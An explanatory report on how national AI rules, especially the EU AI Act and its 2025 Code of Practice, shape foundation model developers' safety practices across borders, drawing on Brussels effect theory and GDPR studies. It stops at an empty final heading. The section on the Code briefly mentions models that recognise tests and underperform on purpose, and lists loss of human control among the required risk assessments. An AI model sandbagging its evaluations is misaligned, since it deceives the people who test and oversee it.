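# How National AI Rules Affect the Safety Practices of Foundation Model Developers at Home and Abroad

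## What is a safety practice, and which country's law applies to a model?

Foundation models are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the models that the rest of the world relies on. A government's decision whether to regulate those companies can change how safe the models are for people in other countries. The size of this effect depends on which safety practice a rule covers and what legal connection the government has to the developer.

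Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), whose definitions the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, a "general-purpose AI model" is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different applications. A "provider" is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

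A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable foundation models. Some laws define this by the amount of computation used in training, others by the company's revenue. The AI Act has a rough equivalent, though it does not use the term. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) matches the most advanced ones, and its provider has extra duties because of "systemic risk". The indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is a hundred times lower, at 10²³ operations.

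OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese. Europe has few developers besides Mistral, which is French. One reason for the imbalance is money. *Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, puts private AI investment in the United States in 2024 at nearly $110 billion, more than five times Europe's total. People all over the world use the models, and firms all over the world adapt them for particular trades. A developer's home country is the one where it is based and trains its models. A host country is one where people use a model built elsewhere. France is both, since it is home to Mistral and host to OpenAI, but most countries are only hosts.

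### Safety practices in the life of a model

A safety practice is anything a developer does to find, reduce or disclose the risks of a model. The table lists the main ones that a law can target, roughly in the order they come up. The last column shows whether a developer offering the same model in several countries can carry out the practice in one country but not another.

| Practice | What the developer does | Can it differ by country? |
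|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Protects the model's parameters (its weights) from theft by outsiders or staff | No |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measures whether the model could help someone to, for example, build a biological weapon or break into a computer network | No |
| Decision to release | Chooses whether, when and to whom to offer the model | Yes, unless it publishes the weights |
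| Usage filters | Blocks certain requests or answers | Yes, if the filter is separate from the model |
| Monitoring | Watches for signs of misuse once people have access | Yes, in principle |
| Incident reports | Informs an authority of serious harm or a malfunction | Yes, though one investigation may serve for all |
| Public disclosure | Publishes test results or its safety framework, the written policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how | Hardly, once the document is online |

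A regional filter is the clearest example of a divisible practice, meaning one that a developer can switch on in one country and off in another. The filter is usually a separate program that checks what users send to the model and what the model returns. The developer can determine roughly where a request comes from, or which country a customer's account belongs to, and apply different rules in France and Kenya without changing the model.

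A capability test is different because it measures a property of the weights, and users in every country get the same weights. If a developer pays virologists to test whether its model gives useful help with a pathogen, the result applies in Kenya as much as in France. If the result is bad, the developer can retrain the model, which changes the product for everyone, or add a filter only in the country whose law demands a response. A rule that requires only the test therefore guarantees people in other countries little more than that the developer knows about the danger.

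Weight security belongs with testing, for a slightly different reason. A developer may keep copies of the weights in data centres on several continents and could guard some better than others, but a thief needs only one copy. Guarding only the copies in one country would therefore not protect even the people in that country.

Whether other practices can differ by country depends on the technique. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, that behavior is part of the weights and applies wherever they are used, unless the developer makes a second version. A developer can choose which countries to release a model in as long as the model stays on its own servers. If it publishes the weights for anyone to run or alter, known as releasing open weights, a release in one country is in practice a release in all of them, and the developer no longer controls filters and monitoring.

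An indivisible practice has limited benefits for people abroad. A capability test covers only the model tested. If a developer keeps a model out of the country whose law requires the test, it may never run the test, and then buyers elsewhere get no benefit from that law. The content of a test can also be too local. Questions in English and French, for example, may reveal little about how the same model behaves in Swahili.

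### Three legal hooks

A country's law applies to a model only if something ties the model, or a company that handles it, to that country. Three such ties matter here: where the developer is established, where someone places the model on the market, and where someone uses its output.

The oldest basis for jurisdiction is establishment, which means a government can regulate a company because the company is on its territory. Officials there can inspect the offices, question the staff and seize assets if a fine goes unpaid. They can do this while a model is still in training, and even if the company never sells it. The home country can therefore intervene early, a power that host countries mostly lack.

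The AI Act covers "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system in their work, if they are established or located in the Union. For providers, Article 2, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country. Being French would not by itself bring a developer under the Act's rules for models if it offered its model only in Brazil.

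Placing a model on the market is thus the legal trigger that matters most for American and Chinese developers in Europe. Under the Act, this happens when a business first supplies a model in the Union for others to use or distribute, whether or not it charges. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, lists several ways to do this: software libraries, direct downloads, physical copies, and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 97*). A developer can come under the Act without having a European office or data centre. If it is based outside the Union, it must appoint an authorised representative inside the Union for regulators to deal with. The European Commission exempts some free and open-source models from this duty, but not those with systemic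 risk.

The Act mostly applies late in a model's development because its obligations are triggered by a sale or something similar. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion is less clear-cut for the largest models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be well before release, and Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It is unclear from the text how far that sentence extends to a model that a company uses only internally.

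The third territorial rule in Article 2 covers providers and deployers outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The European Commission's *Recital 22* explains that a European company could otherwise send data to a contractor abroad, have the contractor run a high-risk system there, and take back the result without the system entering the Union. Parliament and the governments amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* keeps all three territorial rules unchanged.

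This rule applies to AI systems, not to models. A model becomes a system when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, points out that the rule omits models and then tries to define "used in the Union". For outsourcing of the kind in Recital 22, he proposes that the European client uses the output in the Union if the contractor would have placed the system on the Union market by supplying it to that client.

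He finds it harder to decide whether the law covers a company abroad that runs a system for its own purposes but affects people in Europe, such as a foreign head office that screens applicants for a job in Europe. If the system controls a physical environment, he looks at where that environment is. If another EU law already governs the activity, as the EU's data-protection regulation often does, he would use that law's territorial limits. If neither test applies, he looks at where the affected person is. He would also exempt a provider that had done everything reasonable to keep its system's output out of the EU, because the customer, not the provider, triggers the rule. This is one scholar's reading, and a court could prefer a broader one.

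Companies have some control over all these facts. They can move their headquarters, keep a model off a market or forbid customers to use its output there. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, treat distancing from the EU market as a form of "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They had little evidence of how companies had behaved under the AI Act, so they relied on precedents from other fields, such as a car that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck.

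### One model in three countries

For example, a developer in California might train a model above the 10²⁵ threshold and sell API access to it in France. A firm in Nairobi might also buy access, build a tool that scores loan applicants, and sell the scores to a lender in Lyon.

Under the establishment rule, the developer is subject to California and US law, and the Kenyan firm is subject to Kenyan law. If American law required a capability test before release, the developer would have to run it even if it had no customers abroad. Kenya's authorities can tell the Nairobi firm how to handle personal data, but establishment gives them no power over the developer. Kenya could pass a law that reaches the developer based on market placement, because the developer offers its model there.

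The AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so offering the API in France brings the developer under it. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Nairobi firm uses the same weights as customers in France, so it gets a model that the developer has tested and protected, though no Kenyan authority required either. The firm cannot be sure that it gets the same filters, because the European Commission describes the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks as applying "at Union level", and a developer could argue that a safeguard limited to European traffic is enough.

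The Californian company might still be subject to the Act if it withdrew its API from France. If the Nairobi firm sold its scoring tool in the Union, and not just the scores, the model inside would count as placed on the Union market at that point, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Californian company would normally be the model's provider, unless it had clearly excluded the Union from its terms of distribution. In that case, the Commission's guidelines treat the firm that built the model into its product as the provider.

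When the Nairobi firm sells only scores, EU law applies to it because the scores are used in the Union. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) discuss nearly the same case, in which a European lender relies on a credit score produced in an African city, but they say only that it may raise questions under the Act. Under Bartylla's test, the answer looks fairly clear. Giving the Lyon lender the scoring tool itself would have placed the tool on the Union market, so the lender uses the score in the Union, and the Nairobi firm is the provider of a system that may well count as high-risk. This rule does not cover the Californian developer, which supplied only a model. Nor would it cover the Nairobi firm if it sold a fraud-detection tool to a Kenyan bank for use in Kenya. The high-risk duties have been delayed, and the European Commission now expects the whole Act to apply only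 by 2 August 2028.

### Legal duty and voluntary extension

In this example EU law applies outside the Union by its own terms, so the Californian developer and the Nairobi firm would break the law if they ignored it. Lawyers call this extraterritorial application. It differs from a company's choice to follow EU rules where EU law does not require it. If the developer switched on in Kenya the filter it had built for France, it could switch it off there the next day without breaching the AI Act.

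Both are often called the "Brussels effect", a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four meanings: extraterritorial application, imitation by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and the spread of EU rules through international agreements and standards. Bradford emphasizes companies. In the de facto Brussels effect, they apply EU rules outside the EU because one standard is cheaper than several. The de jure Brussels effect usually means that other governments adopt laws modelled on the EU's. Greenleaf also counts extraterritorial application as "de jure", which is defensible but doesn't distinguish a duty the EU imposes from one a foreign parliament has chosen to create.

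Contracts fall somewhere between duty and choice. Okoro and Radeljić point out that an African supplier outside the Act's territorial scope may still find audit clauses, warranties and incident-notification terms in its agreement with a European client. The supplier owes these obligations to the client and can escape them by giving up the business, though a small firm with one large European customer may not feel it has much choice.

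The capability test doesn't fit either description neatly. EU law requires the developer to evaluate the model because it sells the model in France, and Kenyan users benefit even though the developer has not extended any practice to them. This is still regulatory spillover, a change in conduct outside a jurisdiction caused by its rules, if the developer runs the test because of the AI Act. If the Californian developer had already been running the same test on every new model before the Act existed, the test would satisfy the Act without being a result of it.

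## When does a developer apply one country's rules everywhere?

The theory that companies apply one jurisdiction's rules in others began with American cars. California has long set stricter emission limits than other states, and a popular account holds that carmakers responded by building every car to California's standard. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained in 2006 that General Motors finds it cheaper to build one car for the whole country than a special one for California.

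Scholars usually credit the name "California effect" to *Trading Up*, a 1995 book by the political scientist David Vogel. Vogel described companies that had to meet a strict standard in one place and therefore lobbied for similar rules elsewhere. Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel never claimed that California's rules changed the cars sold in states without similar rules.

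If costs drive the effect, a European rule can change the model that people in Kenya use without any action by Kenya's government. If lobbying drives it, Kenya has to pass its own law first, and that law would stay in force even if Europe repealed the original.

Bradford applied the cost version to the EU in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. She argued that an exporter will adopt one global standard when its production is "nondivisible across different markets", or when using a single production process saves more than making a cheaper product for less regulated countries would. A single standard also helps a company keep a uniform brand.

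### Bradford's five conditions

Under Bradford's theory, companies apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere only when that jurisdiction has a large market, regulatory capacity and stringent rules, the targets of those rules can't easily move elsewhere to avoid them (inelasticity), and following different rules in different markets is impractical (non-divisibility). Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted these conditions to AI when the AI Act was still a draft. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, applied them to the nearly final text, which by then had rules for general-purpose models.

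**Market size.** The market must be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market. In industry figures for 2021, Europe accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion spent on AI, or 20%. The European Commission assumed that Europe's share of AI would match its share of software, which gave 22%. The EU's share of world output, which they treated as a minimum, gave 15%. A market's absolute size keeps companies from leaving, and a large share of the world market makes them more likely to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, reports in *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025) that the EU's share of world output is falling. Still, a developer gives up a lot by leaving, because a foundation model costs a great deal to train and comparatively little to offer in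 one more country.

Siegmann and Anderljung add that the companies must operate internationally. EU chemical rules spread abroad because the chemical industry is global, while EU metal rules did not because most metal companies sell within one region. The foundation model industry is closer to the chemical industry in this respect. Having only a few large companies in an industry also helps rules spread, because they can adopt the same standard without fear that a rival will undercut them. Google and Facebook both applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

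**Regulatory capacity.** A government needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Almada and Radu think the EU has the expertise, because it has hired AI specialists and has regulated product safety for decades, but they acknowledge that little is established about how to regulate AI. Experience with toys and medical devices may help officials organise inspections, but they won't learn from it which test shows that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

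**Stringency.** The rule must demand more than other countries' rules on at least one point. Almada and Radu judged in February 2024 that the AI Act did so for general-purpose models with systemic risk. But a rule that is stricter on one point may be weaker on another. Frankenreiter calls two standards "nested" if a company that obeys the stricter one also satisfies the other. If they are not nested, the strictest standard combines several countries' laws, and a developer that follows only the EU's could still break the law elsewhere.

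**Inelastic targets.** The company must not be able to escape the rule easily. An investor can move capital to another country, but a developer that wants French customers has to sell in France. Almada and Radu found a possible escape route inside the Act, because the provider of a system on the high-risk list can declare, without outside approval, that the system does not pose a high risk. A developer has less control over whether its model is classed as posing systemic risk, which depends on a computing threshold or a Commission decision. Siegmann and Anderljung use elasticity as economists do, to mean how far sales fall when compliance raises a product's price or lowers its quality. They expected few Europeans to buy AI abroad but thought that companies might launch products later in Europe than elsewhere.

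Bradford's last condition is **non-divisibility**, which means that a developer cannot practically offer a different version of its product in each market. Almada and Radu argue that most firms build their products on models from a few large suppliers, so a small firm cannot produce an EU version of the underlying model. Even a large supplier may find it too expensive to maintain separate infrastructure for Europe. This argument applies to a model's weights but not to a filter, which a developer can add for one region without changing the weights. A law's testing duties can therefore meet the condition even when its content rules do not.

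### Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions

Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that a de facto Brussels effect was likely for parts of the AI Act, especially for the high-risk systems of large American technology companies. They thought it most likely for products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, and for duties such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional.

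They were less certain about foundation models, which the 2021 draft did not classify as high-risk. They expected an effect for some models, depending on whether the final Act would cover them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance would require "early forking". Early forking is a change made so early in development, for instance in initial training, that the company would have to maintain two separate lines of development.

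The final Act covers foundation models, but the other two factors have so far supported the prediction less. Siegmann and Anderljung expected developers to adapt their models partly because customers building high-risk products would need compliant ones, but the EU has delayed the high-risk duties. The duties for models with systemic risk do not by themselves require a second training run. If those duties benefit people outside the EU, that is more likely because a developer cannot test a model or secure its weights for one market alone than because compliance requires splitting off a separate version early in development.

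Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect less likely to reach China, because the dominant Chinese companies mostly operated only in China and those that sold abroad often already offered separate products there. That description no longer fits developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models people use in many countries.

Siegmann and Anderljung also predicted a de jure effect for parts of the Act, and considered it more likely in China than at the federal level in the United States. In one route they describe, which is close to Vogel's original idea, a multinational that follows EU rules everywhere has higher costs than a local competitor, so it lobbies the local government to impose the same rules on everyone. They found many examples of this with American and Californian regulation but only one with an EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management.

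### The decision as two inequalities

Siegmann and Anderljung divide a company's choice into whether to stay in the regulated market and whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere. In a simplified form, the developer stays if

P > C

where P is its profit in the regulated market before it pays for compliance, and C is the cost of complying there. It then applies the rule worldwide if

D > E

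where D is the cost of keeping two versions, and E is what compliance costs it in the rest of the world. E includes the running costs of compliance there and any sales lost because customers prefer the version without it.

Under this condition, a developer extends the rule when selling the compliant version outside the regulated market is more profitable than selling a separate version there. Profit from the compliant version is its revenue minus the running costs of compliance, while profit from a separate version is its revenue minus the cost of maintaining it alongside the compliant one. E excludes one-off costs, such as designing a filter, because the developer has already paid them to stay in the regulated market. Siegmann and Anderljung's fuller version of the condition also includes the cost of meeting other countries' own rules.

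The following figures are invented. They are for a Californian developer that sells its model in the EU, assuming it would neither run the test nor build the filter without the law.

| Invented figures, in $ million a year | Capability test | Separate content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the EU before compliance (P) | 400 | 400 |
| Cost of compliance in the EU (C) | 20 | 15 |
| Does the developer stay in the EU? | Yes | Yes |
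| Cost of keeping two versions (D) | 100 | 2 |
| Cost of compliance elsewhere (E) | 0 | 50 |
| Does it apply the rule worldwide? | Yes | No |

The capability test costs $20 million no matter how many countries the developer sells in, so E is zero. To sell an untested model outside Europe, the developer would have to train a second model for $100 million, which it would have no reason to do.

The content filter costs $10 million to build and $5 million to run on European traffic. Traffic elsewhere is four times as large, so running the filter there would cost another $20 million. The developer would also lose $30 million in sales because customers there would dislike the extra refusals. Sorting requests by country costs only $2 million, so the developer limits the filter to the EU. If its business outside Europe grew, running costs and lost sales from extending the filter would rise, while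 the cost of sorting requests would stay about the same. The developer would then have even less reason to extend the filter.

A few changes to the figures alter these results:

- **Demand abroad.** If the filter attracted $25 million of new business outside Europe instead of driving customers away, E would be minus $5 million. The developer would use the filter everywhere even if keeping two versions cost nothing.
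- **The technique.** Suppose the developer trained the model to refuse the requests, at the same cost as building the filter but with no running costs. E would then be $30 million in lost sales. If a second version of the model cost $40 million, the refusals would apply worldwide. But a developer with a free choice would pick the separate filter, which costs $17 million in total if limited to Europe.
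- **The release date.** If the law requires the developer to finish the test before a European release, the developer might release the model elsewhere first. Waiting a month everywhere might cost it $60 million in lost sales, and separate launch dates only $5 million. People outside Europe would then use the model for a month before anyone knew the result.

Market size also affects which governments can set the rule. If a country where the developer earned $8 million were the only one to demand the $20 million test, the developer would leave. If the EU already required the same test, the developer could hand over the existing results for almost nothing. Similarly, Siegmann and Anderljung say the de jure effect costs companies less when some of them already comply.

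The two inequalities separate decisions that, as Siegmann and Anderljung note, a company really makes at the same time. A developer that stays must pay C plus the smaller of D and E, so it stays only if P is larger than both costs together. In another invented case, the profit is $30 million, compliance costs $15 million in the EU and $25 million elsewhere, and a second version costs $40 million. The profit exceeds the cost of compliance in the EU, but staying would cost at least $40 million in all. The developer would leave and people elsewhere would gain nothing from the rule, so non-divisibility can prevent a Brussels effect as well as cause one.

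### The record of privacy law

The best evidence on the theory comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies use personal data and gives people rights over it, including the right to have it erased. That spring, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, although American law did not require them. Siegmann and Anderljung describe the GDPR's de facto effect as "robust". They cite a 2019 Princeton student thesis by Jeremy Colvin, who found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to erase their data and the right to transfer it to another service.

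The GDPR does not apply when a website outside the EU serves a visitor outside the EU. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) used this gap to test for a Brussels effect. Web pages often fetch material from other companies' servers, for example to show advertisements or measure traffic, and each request can pass on data about the visitor. The paper counted the third-party domains that 110,706 websites contacted on 33 dates between May 2017 and November 2018.

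The study then grouped the websites by where they and their audiences were located. For each group, it estimated the sudden change when the GDPR took effect, after allowing for permanent differences between websites and for trends before and after that date.

| Website | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
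| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row, which covers 62% of the websites, is the evidence for a Brussels effect. The drop was small and brief. These websites had contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a 2.2% drop is roughly a third of one domain. By mid-November 2018, they were contacting far more outside domains than just before the GDPR. Their use of cookies had returned to its earlier level by October, then fell again around the time new versions of Safari and Firefox began to block tracking cookies.

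Peukert and colleagues had no clean control group, because the GDPR could have influenced websites anywhere, and they do not make strong causal claims. One rival explanation was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018 and might have made websites wary of Facebook. But requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal. The cost of keeping two versions of a website may not explain the results either. The researchers note that companies outside the EU were unsure whether the GDPR applied to them, so some may have reduced tracking as a precaution.

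Frankenreiter studied what companies promised users in their privacy policies. He summarised his article, earlier titled "The Missing 'California Effect' in Data Privacy Law", for ProMarket. He collected the policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. For 357 popular American or other non-EU websites, he collected the version shown to Americans. The other 336 websites were for users in Germany and the United Kingdom. He used software to measure each policy's length, the amount of new text and the use of vocabulary associated with the GDPR.

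Between April and July 2018, half of the policies shown to Americans gained at least 10% new text, compared with about 6% of them in a similar period the previous winter. But 37% gained none, and only 18% changed as much as Google's and Facebook's. The average American policy grew by 17%, while the average European one grew by 60%. Even among American websites known to serve Europeans as well, the average growth was only 19%.

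Frankenreiter also read policies to see who received the GDPR's new rights. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European websites in May 2018 but did not change the American one. WhatsApp explained these rights on its German website but did not change its American policy until 2020. Pinterest showed everyone the same text, which reserved several of the rights for users in Europe. A count of companies with a single worldwide policy would therefore overstate how many gave everyone the same protection.

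Facebook applied different rules to users in different regions, even though it is a standard example of the Brussels effect. According to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter cites, Europeans had to opt in to facial recognition, while Facebook switched it on automatically for many Americans. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook had also replaced its European subsidiary with an American company as the provider for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Some commentators think it did so mainly to keep European regulators from acting on those users' behalf.

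Frankenreiter concludes that only a small minority of the American services adopted GDPR-compliant policies worldwide, and he doubts that those that did were mainly avoiding the cost of keeping two versions. They may have wanted good publicity or a reputation for protecting privacy. The inequality D > E can hold in either case, but a company that extends a rule to protect its reputation may stop when its customers lose interest.

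The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Peukert and colleagues looked for any change in conduct, so even a 2% drop counts. Frankenreiter applied a much stricter test, asking whether companies treated Americans as though the GDPR protected them.

They also measured different practices. Connections to outside servers are part of how a website works, so a company that removes one for European visitors may have to do extra work to keep it for everyone else. But a company can limit a right to erasure with one sentence in its policy, as Pinterest did. Frankenreiter suggested that rules about a product's basic structure or a company's internal procedures might spread even if individual rights did not. He acknowledged that his method would miss changes like those Peukert and colleagues found.

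The studies also sampled different websites. Frankenreiter studied mainly the most visited ones, while the drop that Peukert and colleagues measured came mostly from less popular ones. Frontier developers are more like Amazon than a small website, since they can afford the lawyers and engineers needed to treat countries differently.

Frankenreiter's results therefore give reason not to expect content filters or complaint procedures to spread from Europe by themselves. They are weaker evidence about capability tests. The closest equivalent to those tests in the GDPR may be the duty to appoint a data-protection officer, whose work could improve how a company handles everyone's data, but neither study measured that effect.

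### Could the AI Act export weaker protection?

A cost-driven effect can help or harm people abroad, depending on the rule. Frankenreiter points out in ProMarket that the mechanism that brings Americans better privacy could also lead companies to censor speech. He considers the cost-driven effect more troubling than voluntary extension because companies may impose a foreign standard on customers who would have preferred their own country's.

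Almada and Radu expect the AI Act to have a limited Brussels effect, mainly on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and they fear that it will spread a poor way of protecting fundamental rights. The EU has no general power to legislate on such rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product-safety law. Product-safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that may injure its operator but is harder to apply to discrimination, or to many small intrusions on privacy that add up to a serious one. The Act also leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which private bodies write with little public involvement.

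Almada and Radu describe two ways the EU's AI Act could weaken protection in other countries. Because the EU has a reputation for strict rules, customers and developers may assume that a product that complies with the Act respects people's rights. Developers would then pay less attention to whatever the technical standards omit. Foreign legislatures might also copy the Act along with its gaps, though Almada and Radu consider this less likely. Bradford presented the Brussels effect as an alternative to a "race to the bottom" between countries, but Almada and Radu argue that with the Act, a strict rule could itself lead to weaker standards.

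Almada and Radu also criticise the EU's role in negotiating a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states. The treaty could have protected the rights that the Act leaves out. But according to a draft of the Commission's negotiating instructions, the EU wanted a text fully compatible with the Act. They feared that the EU would turn the treaty into another way to spread the Act's approach.

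Almada and Radu partly answer this objection themselves. Most countries do not have the EU's constitutional limits, so they can copy the Act's technical duties and add a law on individual rights, as a Brazilian bill proposed to do. A defender of the Act could also reply that in a country with no AI rules, an incomplete European standard may still leave people better off than before. The objection also matters less for safety practices such as preventing a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, because product-safety law was designed to protect health and safety.

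False reassurance is still a danger despite this reply. A lender in Nairobi might take a model's compliance with European law as proof that it treats Kenyan borrowers fairly, although nobody has tested it on them. Almada and Radu offer no data on how often buyers make this mistake. A country's power to pass a better law also helps little if it lacks the technical staff to write one. Almada and Radu expect some of these countries to leave the complicated parts to the EU and to copy the Act's weaknesses along with its strengths.

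## What does EU law require of developers based elsewhere?

An American or Chinese developer that offers a foundation model in the EU has the same duties under the AI Act as a European developer such as Mistral, and must also appoint an authorised representative. Article 54, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires the developer to make this appointment by written mandate before placing the model on the EU market. If the representative has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, why it did so.

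The other duties come in two tiers. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Only Article 55 requires developers to test their models for dangers and reduce them.

### The two tiers

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the lower tier. Every provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
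- inform companies that want to build the model into their own products about its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

This tier affects safety mainly through disclosure. A provider must record its tests, but Article 53 does not require it to run any particular one. People outside the EU may also benefit from the documents, since a developer that has described its model's weaknesses for a customer in Lyon can send the same text to one in Nairobi with almost no extra work.

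Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the two sets of documentation if they also publish information on the model's architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exception does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so a Chinese developer with a large enough open-weight model has all the duties.

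Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Engineers often estimate this total by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens (pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

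A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and keeps a public list of the models in this tier.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This power matters because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation, for example by training a small model on a large one's answers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. A model's reach counts as a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Article 51 also requires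 the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the four extra duties of the Californian developer in the earlier example. The developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

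The Act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the Union market, which strengthens the argument that a developer need not reduce a danger that exists only outside the EU, such as in Kenya. Article 55 leaves developers to work out which tests to run, which results should stop a release, and how many days they can take to report a serious incident without "undue delay".

### The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice

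The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in these details. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with developers, governments, academics and civil society. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, a provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

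Suppose the Californian developer from the earlier examples signs the Code and plans a model above the threshold. It needs a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The framework has to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards for each tier, estimate when the company's models will reach the next tier, and set points during development when staff will run lighter tests. The developer must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing the framework, and review the framework at least once a year.

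The developer then identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, which the Commission included when it described these duties to the press (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

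The developer then tests the model. Staff may use question sets, simulated tasks, or experiments that measure how much the model helps a person do something dangerous. They must try as hard as a realistic attacker would, because a weaker effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. They must also allow for the possibility that the model recognises the test and performs worse on purpose.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One exception applies to a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the whole process. Among other things, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known design feature that is likely to increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship that outscores its predecessor normally would not.

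The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could become important for biological and nuclear risks, where few outsiders have both the expertise and the security clearance.

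The developer then compares the results with the tiers in its framework, leaving a margin for error. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, postpone or withdraw it. But the developer writes the tiers itself, and the Code does not set a common limit on, for example, how much help with a pathogen is too much.

The developer explains its decision to release a model in a Model Report, which the AI Office should have by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and it includes any outside evaluator's report or explains why there is none. The AI Office can allow a developer acting in good faith to send the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer sends an interim version first. Developers update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.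 They need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, so customers outside the EU may see much less than the AI Office does.

After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The time limit for the initial report runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the initial report |
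|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code covers more incidents than the definition in Article 3 of the Act, which lists harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment but not cybersecurity breaches as such. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that a break-in at another company is not a serious incident unless it causes one of those harms.

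### Who signed, and who did not

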